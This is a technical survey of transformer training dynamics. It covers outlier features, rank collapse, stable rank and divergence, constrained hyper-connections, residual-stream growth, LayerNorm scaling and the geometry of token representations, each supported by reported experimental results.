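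Researchers call neurons with far larger activations than the rest outlier features. They make it hard to store a model at low precision, because a number format wide enough for the outliers is too coarse for everything else. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured them by kurtosis. If $s_j$ is the root mean square activation of neuron $j$ over all tokens and $d$ is the width, the kurtosis is

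$$K = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

It is 1 when all neurons are equally active and $d$ when only one is active.

He and colleagues found an equation that links kurtosis to the similarity between tokens. If all token vectors have the same length, it becomes

$$K + R = d \times \text{(average squared cosine similarity)},$$

where $R$ measures how correlated different neurons are and can't be negative. In a layer 2,048 wide, a similarity of 0.1 between every pair of tokens therefore limits the kurtosis to about 20, while a similarity of 0.8 allows it to reach about 1,300. The equation holds for any weights, trained or not.

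High similarity makes extreme outliers possible but not inevitable. If every token were the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, the similarity would be 1, but the kurtosis would also be 1 because all the neurons would be equally active. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous, so the claim that similarity leads to outliers rests on experiments.

In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers was also the closest to rank collapse. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and its average token similarity above 0.8, at similar points in training. Kurtosis and similarity also rose and fell together in other layers, and weakening the sublayers' contributions to the residual stream reduced both. Similarity is therefore a good indicator of outliers during training, but He and colleagues did not forecast the later rise in similarity from the initial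 weights.

They then designed a block without the usual normalisation layers. Following signal-propagation theory, it scales sublayer outputs by about one over the square root of depth. It also normalises queries and keys to prevent entropy collapse. Training was unstable without this query and key normalisation, so good propagation at initialisation could not replace everything that normalisation does. At 7 billion parameters, the new block kept the kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 with pre-norm, and matched the pre-norm loss over 6 billion tokens of training.

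Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, as did a larger constant in Adam, although the latter slowed learning in the 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of optimiser had a particularly large effect. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, whereas SOAP first rotates the weights into a different set of directions. He and colleagues compared the two in models with 125 million parameters, measuring perplexity before and after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits:

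| Block | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.4 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| New block | AdamW | 12.0 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| New block | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The optimiser causes a twelvefold difference in kurtosis between the two pre-norm models. They have the same architecture, so a calculation from their initial weights would predict the same result for both.

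### Rank collapse in the middle of training

The theory of rank collapse describes random weights, but a partly trained model can also be made to collapse. *Force without transmission* trained language models with 12 and 24 layers and reduced the strength of the skip connection from 1 to 0.02 between steps 1,500 and 3,000. The token representations collapsed to almost a single direction, and the loss ended near 7.6, about what a model would get from token frequencies alone.

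The researchers continued training with extra loss terms that rewarded differences between tokens. None of the 40 runs trained this way recovered, nor did any in a repeat with ten new networks. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the query and key gradients were below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had predicted these vanishing gradients for random networks, and here they also occurred after training had changed the weights.

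Restoring the skip connection to full strength raised these gradients at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. Restoring it gradually separated the tokens again in all 18 networks, but only once the skip connection was at least 12 times as strong as it had been when the tokens collapsed. At a strength of 0.1, healthy networks had stayed healthy but most collapsed ones did not recover, so the outcome depends on the network's history as well as the strength of the skip connection. Even after the tokens had separated, the loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 above that of a healthy network.

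Weakening a skip connection to 2% of its strength is an extreme intervention. At 3%, none of the 12-layer networks collapsed. With the skip connection intact, even initial weights 16 times their normal size caused no lasting collapse. Raising the learning rate 16-fold for 200 steps made the tokens collapse, but all eight networks later separated them again without intervention. The experiments support the theory's account of why a collapsed network can't learn where to attend, but they don't suggest that ordinary training often leads to this state.

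### Falling stable rank before divergence

In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied rank loss in the weight matrices instead of the tokens. They measured it by the stable rank, as Nait Saada and colleagues did for tokens. If a matrix's stable rank falls from 100 to 4 while the sum of its squared singular values stays the same, its largest singular value becomes five times as large. The variance of the weights does not change, so a theory that tracks only variance would miss this increase.

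In a 24-layer model with 5 million parameters, the stable rank in the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, and training failed around step 30,000. The directions that neighbouring layers stretched most also became more closely aligned. If each layer's Jacobian stretches some direction by at least $M$, and the alignment between neighbouring layers is at least $a$, where 1 is perfect, then the Jacobian of all $L$ layers stretches some direction by at least

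$$\frac{(aM)^L}{a}.$$

With $M=2$ and 24 layers, raising the alignment from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the guaranteed factor from almost nothing to about 100,000. There is no reason to expect neighbouring layers with random weights to align this closely.

MSign interrupts this process. Every 100 steps, it makes all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix equal while keeping the sum of their squares the same. Ren and colleagues tested it on models with 5 million, 40 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With AdamW alone, training failed after about 30,000, 50,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps, respectively. With MSign, all four trained stably, and the three larger ones trained 5% to 7% more slowly.

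In the two smaller models, applying MSign only to attention prevented failure, but applying it only to the MLPs did not. This suggests that the problem develops in attention, where growing logits could also be involved. The main comparisons were with plain AdamW, so they don't show whether query-key normalisation would have been enough to prevent failure. Ren and colleagues say that their explanation of why stable rank falls rests on strong assumptions, and that other mechanisms can cause failure. In the smallest model, falling stable rank gave warning thousands of steps before failure, but only once training was well under way.

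### Mixing several residual streams

Signals can also grow because a model learns to amplify its own skip connections. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The skip connection therefore multiplies the signal by a different learned matrix at each layer instead of carrying it forward unchanged. If each of 60 such matrices amplifies the signal by 14%, the signal grows by a factor of about 2,600.

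Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured the gain in a 27-billion-parameter language model by multiplying the mixing matrices together and taking the largest sum of absolute values in any row or column. This gain peaked near 3,000. The loss jumped around step 12,000, at the same time as the gradients became unstable.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections address this by requiring the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the average over all streams unchanged. Such a matrix has no singular value above 1, and the product of several such matrices is another of the same kind, so the bound holds at any depth and throughout training. In practice, an algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns 20 times, which meets the condition only approximately, and the measured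 gain reached about 1.6.

The constraint limits growth but not shrinkage. Suppose two streams each keep 90% of their own signal and take 10% from the other. Their average stays the same, but each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.8, leaving about 0.1% of it after 30 layers. Attention makes tokens converge by averaging in much the same way. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that the product of the mixing matrices over 30 or more layers is almost uniform. The streams can still differ, because each layer can add different amounts of its output to each one.

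The constrained model finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary transformer, and training took 6.7% longer. It also did better on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual stream | Unconstrained mixing | Constrained mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
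| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement came from having several streams, since the unstable model also did much better than the ordinary one. The constraint mainly makes larger training runs safer.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports using constrained mixing in both of its models, but the loss still jumped suddenly during training. The developers traced these jumps to unusually large activations in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The constraint on $B_l$ does not limit what happens inside those layers. Choosing the experts with slightly older weights and limiting the size of activations inside each expert kept training stable. The developers found both changes by experiment and say that a full theoretical explanation "remains an open question".

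## Residual growth and weakly used deep layers

Growth in the residual stream can also weaken a model whose training never fails. In a pre-norm transformer, the stream can grow with depth while the sublayers' outputs stay about the same size, so later layers change it proportionally less. The argument starts from random weights, but researchers have used it to explain why deleting one of the later layers of a trained language model often reduces accuracy only slightly.

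### A stream that gains one unit of variance per layer

Suppose the token embeddings have variance 1, and every layer adds an output of variance 1 that is uncorrelated with what is already in the stream. The variances add, so layer $\ell$ receives a stream of variance $\ell$, and its output is $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ times as long as the stream. Layer 1's output is as long as the stream and turns it by 45 degrees, while layer 64's is an eighth as long and turns it by about 7 degrees.

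The sublayers' contribution to each layer's Jacobian also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, as in the normalised networks that Doshi and colleagues analysed, so the Jacobian approaches the identity.

The calculation predicts that each late layer changes the stream only slightly, but not that the late layers are useless. Every layer contributes the same amount to the final stream, so in a 64-layer network the last 32 layers supply about half its variance. Together they turn it by about 45 degrees.

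Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They derive that the variance grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. If the growth is exponential, their upper bound on the whole network's Jacobian levels off at a constant as layers are added. They infer that deep layers act almost like the identity and learn little.

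Weights of constant size can't make the residual stream grow exponentially. A layer with a fixed output size lengthens the stream most when its output points in the stream's direction. Even then, the stream's length grows in proportion to depth $\ell$, and its variance in proportion to $\ell^2$. Exponential growth requires later layers to add longer vectors, and then their outputs are no longer small compared with the stream.

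### Growth in trained models

Near-exponential growth does occur after training. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and found that the residual stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. Adding one unit of variance per layer would have increased it by a factor of about 2.9. To increase the norm by 4.5%, a layer's output must have a norm at least 4.5% of the stream's, or about 30% if the output is perpendicular to the stream. The outputs of most late layers therefore grew along with the stream, although attention's outputs fell behind after about layer 30.

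Heimersheim and Turner traced part of the growth to the weights. Attention's combined value and output matrices grew across layers at about the same rate as its outputs. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produced exponentially growing outputs even for random inputs of fixed size. Weights drawn with the same variance in every layer would show neither pattern, so a calculation at initialisation misses this source of growth. Their best guess is that normalisation makes old information hard to delete, but a layer can mask it by writing something slightly larger.

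The residual stream grew faster than exponentially in two other models, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, and shrank in some models from the research group EleutherAI. Adding unrelated vectors can't shrink the stream, so some layers in those EleutherAI models must have been cancelling part of what earlier layers wrote.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's output relative to the residual stream on ten school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The calculation correctly predicts that late layers contribute relatively less, but it predicts a smooth decline that is steepest at the start rather than a sharp drop near the middle.

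The Qwen 3 models depart further from this pattern. Their later layers' contributions stayed more stable than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. All of these models are pre-norm, so the placement of normalisation alone does not determine the pattern.

### What happens when a layer is missing

Sun and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from models in the Qwen3, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek families, without retraining, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Deleting a layer beyond about the 18th usually had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while deleting early layers reduced it severely. The pattern was reversed in BERT-Large, a post-norm model that they tested on reading comprehension.

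BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was placed. They found the same contrast. This is good evidence that placement affects which layers a model relies on, but relying on deep layers did not make the model better. In their main comparison at this size, post-norm had a slightly higher perplexity (26.95) than pre-norm (26.73).

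Deletion tests also make early layers look more important, and would do so even if all the layers did equally useful work. In the stream that gains one unit of variance per layer, deleting layer 2 removes a third of the variance that layer 3 should receive and disturbs the input of every later layer. Deleting the second-to-last layer disturbs only the last layer's input, and only slightly.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer in Llama 3.1 70B changed the outputs of the layers after it much less than skipping an early one did, but changed the model's predictions about as much. When they skipped layers only for the earlier tokens in a sequence, skipping those in the second half of the network hardly affected the predictions for later tokens. The late layers seem to adjust the probabilities for the next token, largely independently of one another, and compute little that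 later tokens need. A multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss such adjustments, because the answer changes only if a different option becomes the most likely.

### LayerNorm scaling

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm scaling, multiplies the output of each layer normalisation in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ before the sublayer uses it. It lowered perplexity in all four LLaMA-style models in their main comparison:

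| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

They also trained OLMo models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. At 7 billion parameters, the scaling lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50, a 17% reduction in perplexity. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 without the scaling and 25 with it. Deleting deep layers did more damage to the model trained with the scaling.

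Many developers already limit the growth of the residual stream with scaled initialisation, which gives some weight matrices smaller starting values in deeper networks. LayerNorm scaling works less well when combined with it, so Sun and colleagues recommend removing scaled initialisation when using their method. In the 250-million-parameter model, scaled initialisation alone lowered perplexity from 21.92 to 20.98, LayerNorm scaling alone lowered it to 20.35, and the two together lowered it to 20.79. Scaled initialisation alone therefore achieved 60% of the improvement from LayerNorm scaling. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, LayerNorm scaling reached a loss of 2.85, against 2.96 with OLMo's scaled initialisation.

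*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes another way to control the outputs in a large language model, which is to normalise them directly, with learned scales that start smaller in deeper networks. This was meant to stabilise training, not to make better use of the late layers.

The theory does not explain why LayerNorm scaling helps. If a sublayer's output is proportional to its input, layer $\ell$ adds a variance of only $1/\ell$ at initialisation, and the stream grows roughly as the logarithm of depth. The length of a layer's output relative to the stream is then:

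| Layer | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The stream grows more slowly, but the outputs shrink even more, so late layers start out closer to the identity than before. Sun and colleagues' bound is consistent with this. If the variance grows in proportion to $\ell$, the leading part of each factor in the bound is $1 + A/\ell^{1.5}$ for some constant $A$, so the product of the factors stays bounded as depth increases, although Sun and colleagues state that it grows. If the remedy makes deep layers more useful, it must do so through its effects on training.

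Later tests were less favourable. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested LayerNorm scaling on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens respectively. The scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. With scaling, the larger model did better on synthetic reasoning tasks (44.4% against 34.8%) and worse on mathematical word problems (11.0% against 13.8%). By the paper's measures, the scaling moved computation into earlier layers, the opposite of its intended effect.

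Kapl and colleagues suggest that the benefit fades in larger models, but Sun and colleagues had found it at 7 billion parameters. Training length may matter more than model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 235 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter one was trained on fewer than three.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports experiments with up to 512 layers, in which models with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method did not prevent LayerNorm scaling from breaking down with depth.

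### Why late layers may be removable

Removable layers have at least three possible explanations. The growing residual stream may leave late layers too weak to learn, which would be a propagation defect. Many layers may learn to make similar small corrections because this works well, so losing one matters little. Or most text may not require many steps of computation.

Growing a model during training is a good test of the propagation defect because it changes how the layers develop without changing the final architecture. Kapl and colleagues started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones until the model had 24. They compared the grown models with a conventional one, trained with all 24 layers from the start, and trained a small readout on each layer to estimate what information it held. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the conventional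 model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

Pre-norm therefore does not make weak late layers inevitable. The grown models reached almost the same loss as the conventional one with 23% less training compute. They also did better on mathematical word problems, scoring 16.1% and 18.6% with two ways of choosing which layers to copy. The conventional model's late layers could have done more useful work, but next-token loss barely showed this.

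The training objective also seems to affect how many layers a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics problems, either to predict both question and answer or to predict only the answer. The models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers to process it. The architecture was the same, so stream growth at initialisation can't account for the difference. This evidence is preliminary because the researchers based their judgement on four examples. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on similar problems had only a marginal effect.

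Language models evidently don't use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no increase for harder mathematics problems or for questions that need more reasoning steps. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of depth in use changed little between common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. It also changed little with model size or with training for long chains of reasoning. These results may weaken the explanation that deep layers are little used because most text is easy, but they don't rule it out, since models pretrained on mostly easy text could have learned one fixed routine for everything.

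That share depends heavily on how it is measured. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on school mathematics, Hu and colleagues put it at 73% if useful computation ends when layers switch from erasing to reinforcing what is in the residual stream, and at 95% if it ends when the top five candidate tokens start to overlap with the final ones. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable.

Several results support the view that layers are redundant. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen2.5 14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar computation over more, smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) links how loss falls with depth to similarity between layers. On this account, extra layers can be useful even if no single one is essential.

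Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra layers add in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted it as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. Going from 12 to 32 layers raised the number of effective layers from 12 to 18 and lowered perplexity from 13.72 to 13.47. The paper's table lists all 12 layers of the shallow model as effective, but its text gives 75%, so it is uncertain how much the share of effective layers fell. Either way, the deeper model had many more layers that did little.

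The pattern also appears outside human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models, including some trained to fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next one, and found that useful computation was often concentrated in a subset of layers.

Muhtar and colleagues find some support for a propagation defect. Stronger weight decay, longer contexts and mixture-of-experts layers were all associated with lower variance in the residual stream and more effective layers. But each of these changes also affects much else in training. Csordás and colleagues used the same theory to argue that weight decay should make late layers weaker, because it limits how much their weights can grow to match the growing stream. The theory can therefore support opposite predictions, depending on whether weight decay slows the stream's growth more than it shrinks the late layers'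 outputs. Measuring both in the same training runs would show which effect is larger.

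## Token geometry in trained and untrained language models

Song and colleagues measured the same two quantities in trained models and in copies with random weights to see whether token representations move through the layers in the same way. Deletion tests show only which layers a trained model relies on.

### Two coordinates for a document

For a given document and layer, let $\delta$ be the average of the document's token vectors minus the average over all the other documents. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the document's own token vectors along their $i$-th principal direction. The two coordinates are

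$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The document distinguishability $u$ is large if a document's tokens lie far from those of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The document dimension $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which a document's tokens vary. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, $d_C$ is $k$. Rotating or rescaling all the token vectors changes neither number, so models of different widths can be plotted on one diagram.

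Rank collapse within a document makes $u$ very large because its token vectors hardly vary. When $u$ is close to zero, a token's vector carries almost no information about which document it came from.

Song and colleagues used 96 long documents, split equally among books, scientific papers and government reports, and fed in up to 16,384 tokens from each document. They left out the first 16 tokens and any token whose vector was more than eight times the median length, since a few such tokens could dominate the averages.

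### Random weights in trained architectures

Each untrained network had the architecture, trained embedding table and final normalisation of one of eight trained models, but everything inside the transformer blocks was replaced with random numbers of standard deviation $\sigma$. The scales of the normalisation layers were left at 1 in some runs and also drawn at random in others. With $\sigma$ between 0.005 and 1, this gave 156 networks.

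With small weights, most networks drifted towards high $u$ and low $d_C$ (collapse). With large weights, most drifted towards low $u$ and high $d_C$ (noise). Judged by the second half of their layers, 58 networks collapsed, 90 went to noise, and 8 stayed in between. With ordinary normalisation scales, the switch from collapse to noise came between $\sigma = 0.014$ and $\sigma = 0.04$, a range that includes 0.02, the default for these architectures in a widely used software library.

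The switch occurs roughly where Giorlandino and Goldt's theory of entropy collapse predicts. With normalised inputs and a residual stream of width $D$, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about $D\sigma^2$. For 16,384 orthogonal tokens, attention concentrates on a few of them once the standard deviation reaches about 4.4, which corresponds to $\sigma = 0.033$ when $D = 4{,}096$. However, the match does not prove that attention caused the switch, because the MLP weights grew along with the attention weights and Song and colleagues measured only the residual stream.

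The theory also fits how the drift slows with depth. For a pre-norm network, it predicts that quantities such as gradient size and token similarity change as a power of depth, so their logarithms change at each layer by an amount proportional to one over the layer number. In the random networks, this change scaled as the layer number to the power −0.93 (the median over runs), close to the predicted −1.

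### Where trained models settle

The eight trained models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite families. In all of them, $u$ rose quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, while $d_C$ rose slightly and then declined. The models ended close together, around $u = 1.08$ and $d_C = 117$. The table compares how far the networks in each group typically lay from the group's average position.

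| Group | Spread in log10 units | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trained models | 0.085 | 1.2 |
| 24 random networks, $\sigma = 1$, random normalisation scales | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 24 random networks, $\sigma = 0.02$, random normalisation scales | 1.25 | 18 |
| 24 random networks, $\sigma = 0.02$, ordinary normalisation scales | 1.38 | 24 |

This is strong evidence that training makes different architectures more alike in these two respects, but the comparison exaggerates how different they are initially. Signal-propagation theory describes initial weights by $\sigma_w^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ times the width. At $\sigma = 0.02$, $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.6 for the narrowest model and 2.0 for the widest, so according to the theory they should not behave alike. A fairer comparison would give every architecture the same $\sigma_w$.

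Song and colleagues then asked what keeps the trained models in place. Let $x_t$ be a document's position on the diagram after layer $t$, in logarithmic units, and $v_t$ the step that took it there. They fitted

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t ,$$

where $F$ is the average push at each position, $\alpha$ is the share of the previous step that carries over, and $\eta_t$ is random variation. Each group of networks got its own fit.

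In the random networks, $\alpha$ was 0.29 and the push near the trained models' position formed a saddle, which pulls documents in along one direction and pushes them away along another. In the trained models, $\alpha$ was about zero and the push pointed inwards from every side, so the position was a stable point. The gap between neighbouring paths grew by about 2.2% per layer in the random networks and shrank by about 1.1% per layer in the trained ones. These signs stayed the same when Song and colleagues left out any one architecture or used only half the documents.

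The pull in trained models is weak. It shrinks a gap by 1.1% per layer, or about a quarter over 28 layers, and the random variation in a typical step is about twice as large as the pull. Separate fits to the eight trained models all showed contraction, with a median of 2.7% per layer.

The saddle is less certain, because the fit pools random networks with different values of $\sigma$. Networks with small weights supply most of the data on the collapse side, and networks with large weights supply most of it on the noise side. The pooled pushes on the two sides could therefore point away from each other even if no single network had a saddle. Fitting many networks with the same $\sigma$ would settle whether pooling produces the saddle.

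The dynamics of random networks do not apply to trained ones, whose steps stop shrinking in the later layers. A recursion for random weights can predict the drift but not where training makes it stop.

### Following one model through training

Song and colleagues also measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a model whose developers released its weights from many stages of training. At step 256, almost none of the positions in its later layers were in the trained models' region. At step 512, most were, and $\alpha$ had dropped to near zero. Training lasted 143,000 steps, so the model entered the region within the first 0.4% of training. Being in the region therefore doesn't distinguish a barely trained model from a fully trained one.

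They interpret the change as a phase transition. But Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change may have been gradual over those 256 steps. The contraction rate turned positive without a jump. A sharper change in larger models would support the interpretation, but the study followed only one model.

Pythia is also the closest thing to an independent test, because the region's boundary was drawn using the eight other models and the random networks. Pythia did enter the region, but the finished model ended up at $u = 0.63$ and $d_C = 27$. Its distance from the centre of the other eight is eight times their typical spread. Its shorter inputs, of 2,048 tokens, may account for part of the difference. Five of the other eight are Qwen models, so their tight cluster may also partly reflect one developer's methods.

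Song and colleagues suggest that good initial weights work because they start a network near the trained region, so training only has to keep it there. They found that random networks near the switch from collapse to noise lie close to that region. Before training, 89% of Pythia's late-layer positions were already in the region, although they were still drifting. However, training first moved them out and then brought them back. Song and colleagues did not train any of the 156 random networks, so they could not check whether those that started closest to the region would learn best.

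### Whether trained models are collapsed depends on the measure

*To Align or Not To Align* measured how far training moves models from their initial geometry by comparing which inputs have similar representations in each network. The average overlap was about 0.54 between two random networks from different families, but 0.19 between a pretrained network and a random one.

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured token similarity. In OLMo 3 7B, similarity rose with depth most consistently before training. This trend weakened during training and eventually reversed, so training counteracted collapse.

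Liu and colleagues also found that the rise in similarity depends on model size. Similarity rose sharply with depth in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, but less in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. Among four small models that differed only in the width of their MLPs, it also rose less in the wider ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a single region for all trained models, though Song and colleagues tested no models below 1.4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues mostly report the rank correlation between similarity and layer number, which measures how consistently similarity rises but not by how much, so a steady rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would score the maximum of 1.

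The main difference is probably that Song and colleagues subtract the average vector shared by all documents, while ordinary cosine similarity includes it. Suppose each token vector has three perpendicular parts: one with squared length 4 that is the same for all documents, one with squared length 0.1 that is specific to the document, and one with squared length 1 that is specific to the token and spread evenly over 100 directions. Then $u$ is 1 and $d_C$ is 100, close to where the trained models settled, but the token similarity is 0.8 and the stable rank is about 1.2, both of which suggest the vectors have nearly collapsed.

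Removing the shared part also matters when comparing sequences. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that the last-token representations of different sequences grow more similar with depth in random transformers, which makes an untrained model assign much higher probability to certain next tokens whatever the input. The representations can grow more similar even while $u$ rises, because calculating $u$ removes what all documents share and divides the rest by the variation within each document.

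### Effective rank over the course of training

The most common single measure of geometry in trained models is the effective rank. If a fraction $p_i$ of the variance lies along direction $i$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

The effective rank gives more weight to weak directions than other measures do. If one direction has half the variance and 99 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 20, while the formula for $d_C$ gives about 4.

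*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effective rank of last-token representations in OLMo and Pythia checkpoints fell quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily. As the rank grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the second fall in rank, so a higher rank does not simply mean a better model.

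They also removed directions from the representations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1.4B normally scored 86.6%. Without its ten strongest directions it still scored 85.5%, but with only those ten it scored 23.2%, about the same as guessing. Measures based on variance give most weight to the strongest directions, which mattered little for this task.

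Li, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They measured the average cosine distance between final-layer representations in Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral models, and found that texts with more widely spread representations had lower perplexity. The relationship appeared mainly after training. A related measure, computed from the output vectors of digits and everyday words, correctly ranked nine Qwen models by their accuracy on mathematics problems.

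Spread and rank are different properties, so both findings can be true. If half the vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, the average cosine distance is about 1, the same as for random directions, but the vectors vary along only one line. The comparison of texts also shows which inputs are easy for a given model, not which model is better. The nine Qwen models differ in ability, but they also differ in size and in how much mathematics they were trained on, and either could affect both accuracy and geometry.

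### Separating geometry from training settings

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data. They compared the loss with the geometry of the final representations and of the unembedding matrix, which converts those representations into scores for each possible next token.

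| Measure | Rank correlation with loss | After controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Similarity between its rows | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Effective rank of final representations | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Similarity between final representations | 0.39 | −0.03 |

Controlling for the settings almost eliminated the strong correlations. Adding either effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and data explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss. Larger batches raised the rank of the unembedding matrix steadily, whereas the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but it helped some models and hurt others.

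Low rank alone does not cause small Pythia models to get worse late in training, although earlier studies attributed the decline to it. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose as the rank dropped sharply. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with almost the same configuration, the rank did not drop sharply and the loss did not rise. With less data and a smaller batch, the OLMo model's rank fell a long way, but its loss still did not rise.

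These results show that effective rank adds little to a forecast once we know how the model was trained. Rank could still have a causal role, because if a larger batch lowered the loss by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would hide that effect. The pattern may also change with scale, since the correlation for the unembedding matrix stayed at −0.48 among the 75-million-parameter models, though there were only 18.

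### Training models not to collapse

Changing the geometry directly is a better test of cause and effect. Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises small angles between token vectors,

$$\log \sum_{i\neq j} e^{-\theta_{ij}/\pi},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between tokens $i$ and $j$. They continued training four GPT-2 and Qwen3 models on 200 million tokens, with and without this term. It made the tokens in GPT-2 less similar, and it raised average scores on ten language tasks by 0.7 to 1.5 points across the four models.

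The gains do not grow with the strength of the penalty. In GPT-2, multiplying the standard penalty weight by five or ten made the average score worse. Periodically resetting the token embeddings, a method that does not target similarity, worked almost as well as the penalty in GPT-2 but not in GPT-2 medium.

They also pretrained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The average score across ten tasks rose from 34.8 to 36.0, but scores fell on four of them. TruthfulQA accounted for more than 60% of the total gain, and without it the average would have risen by about half a point.

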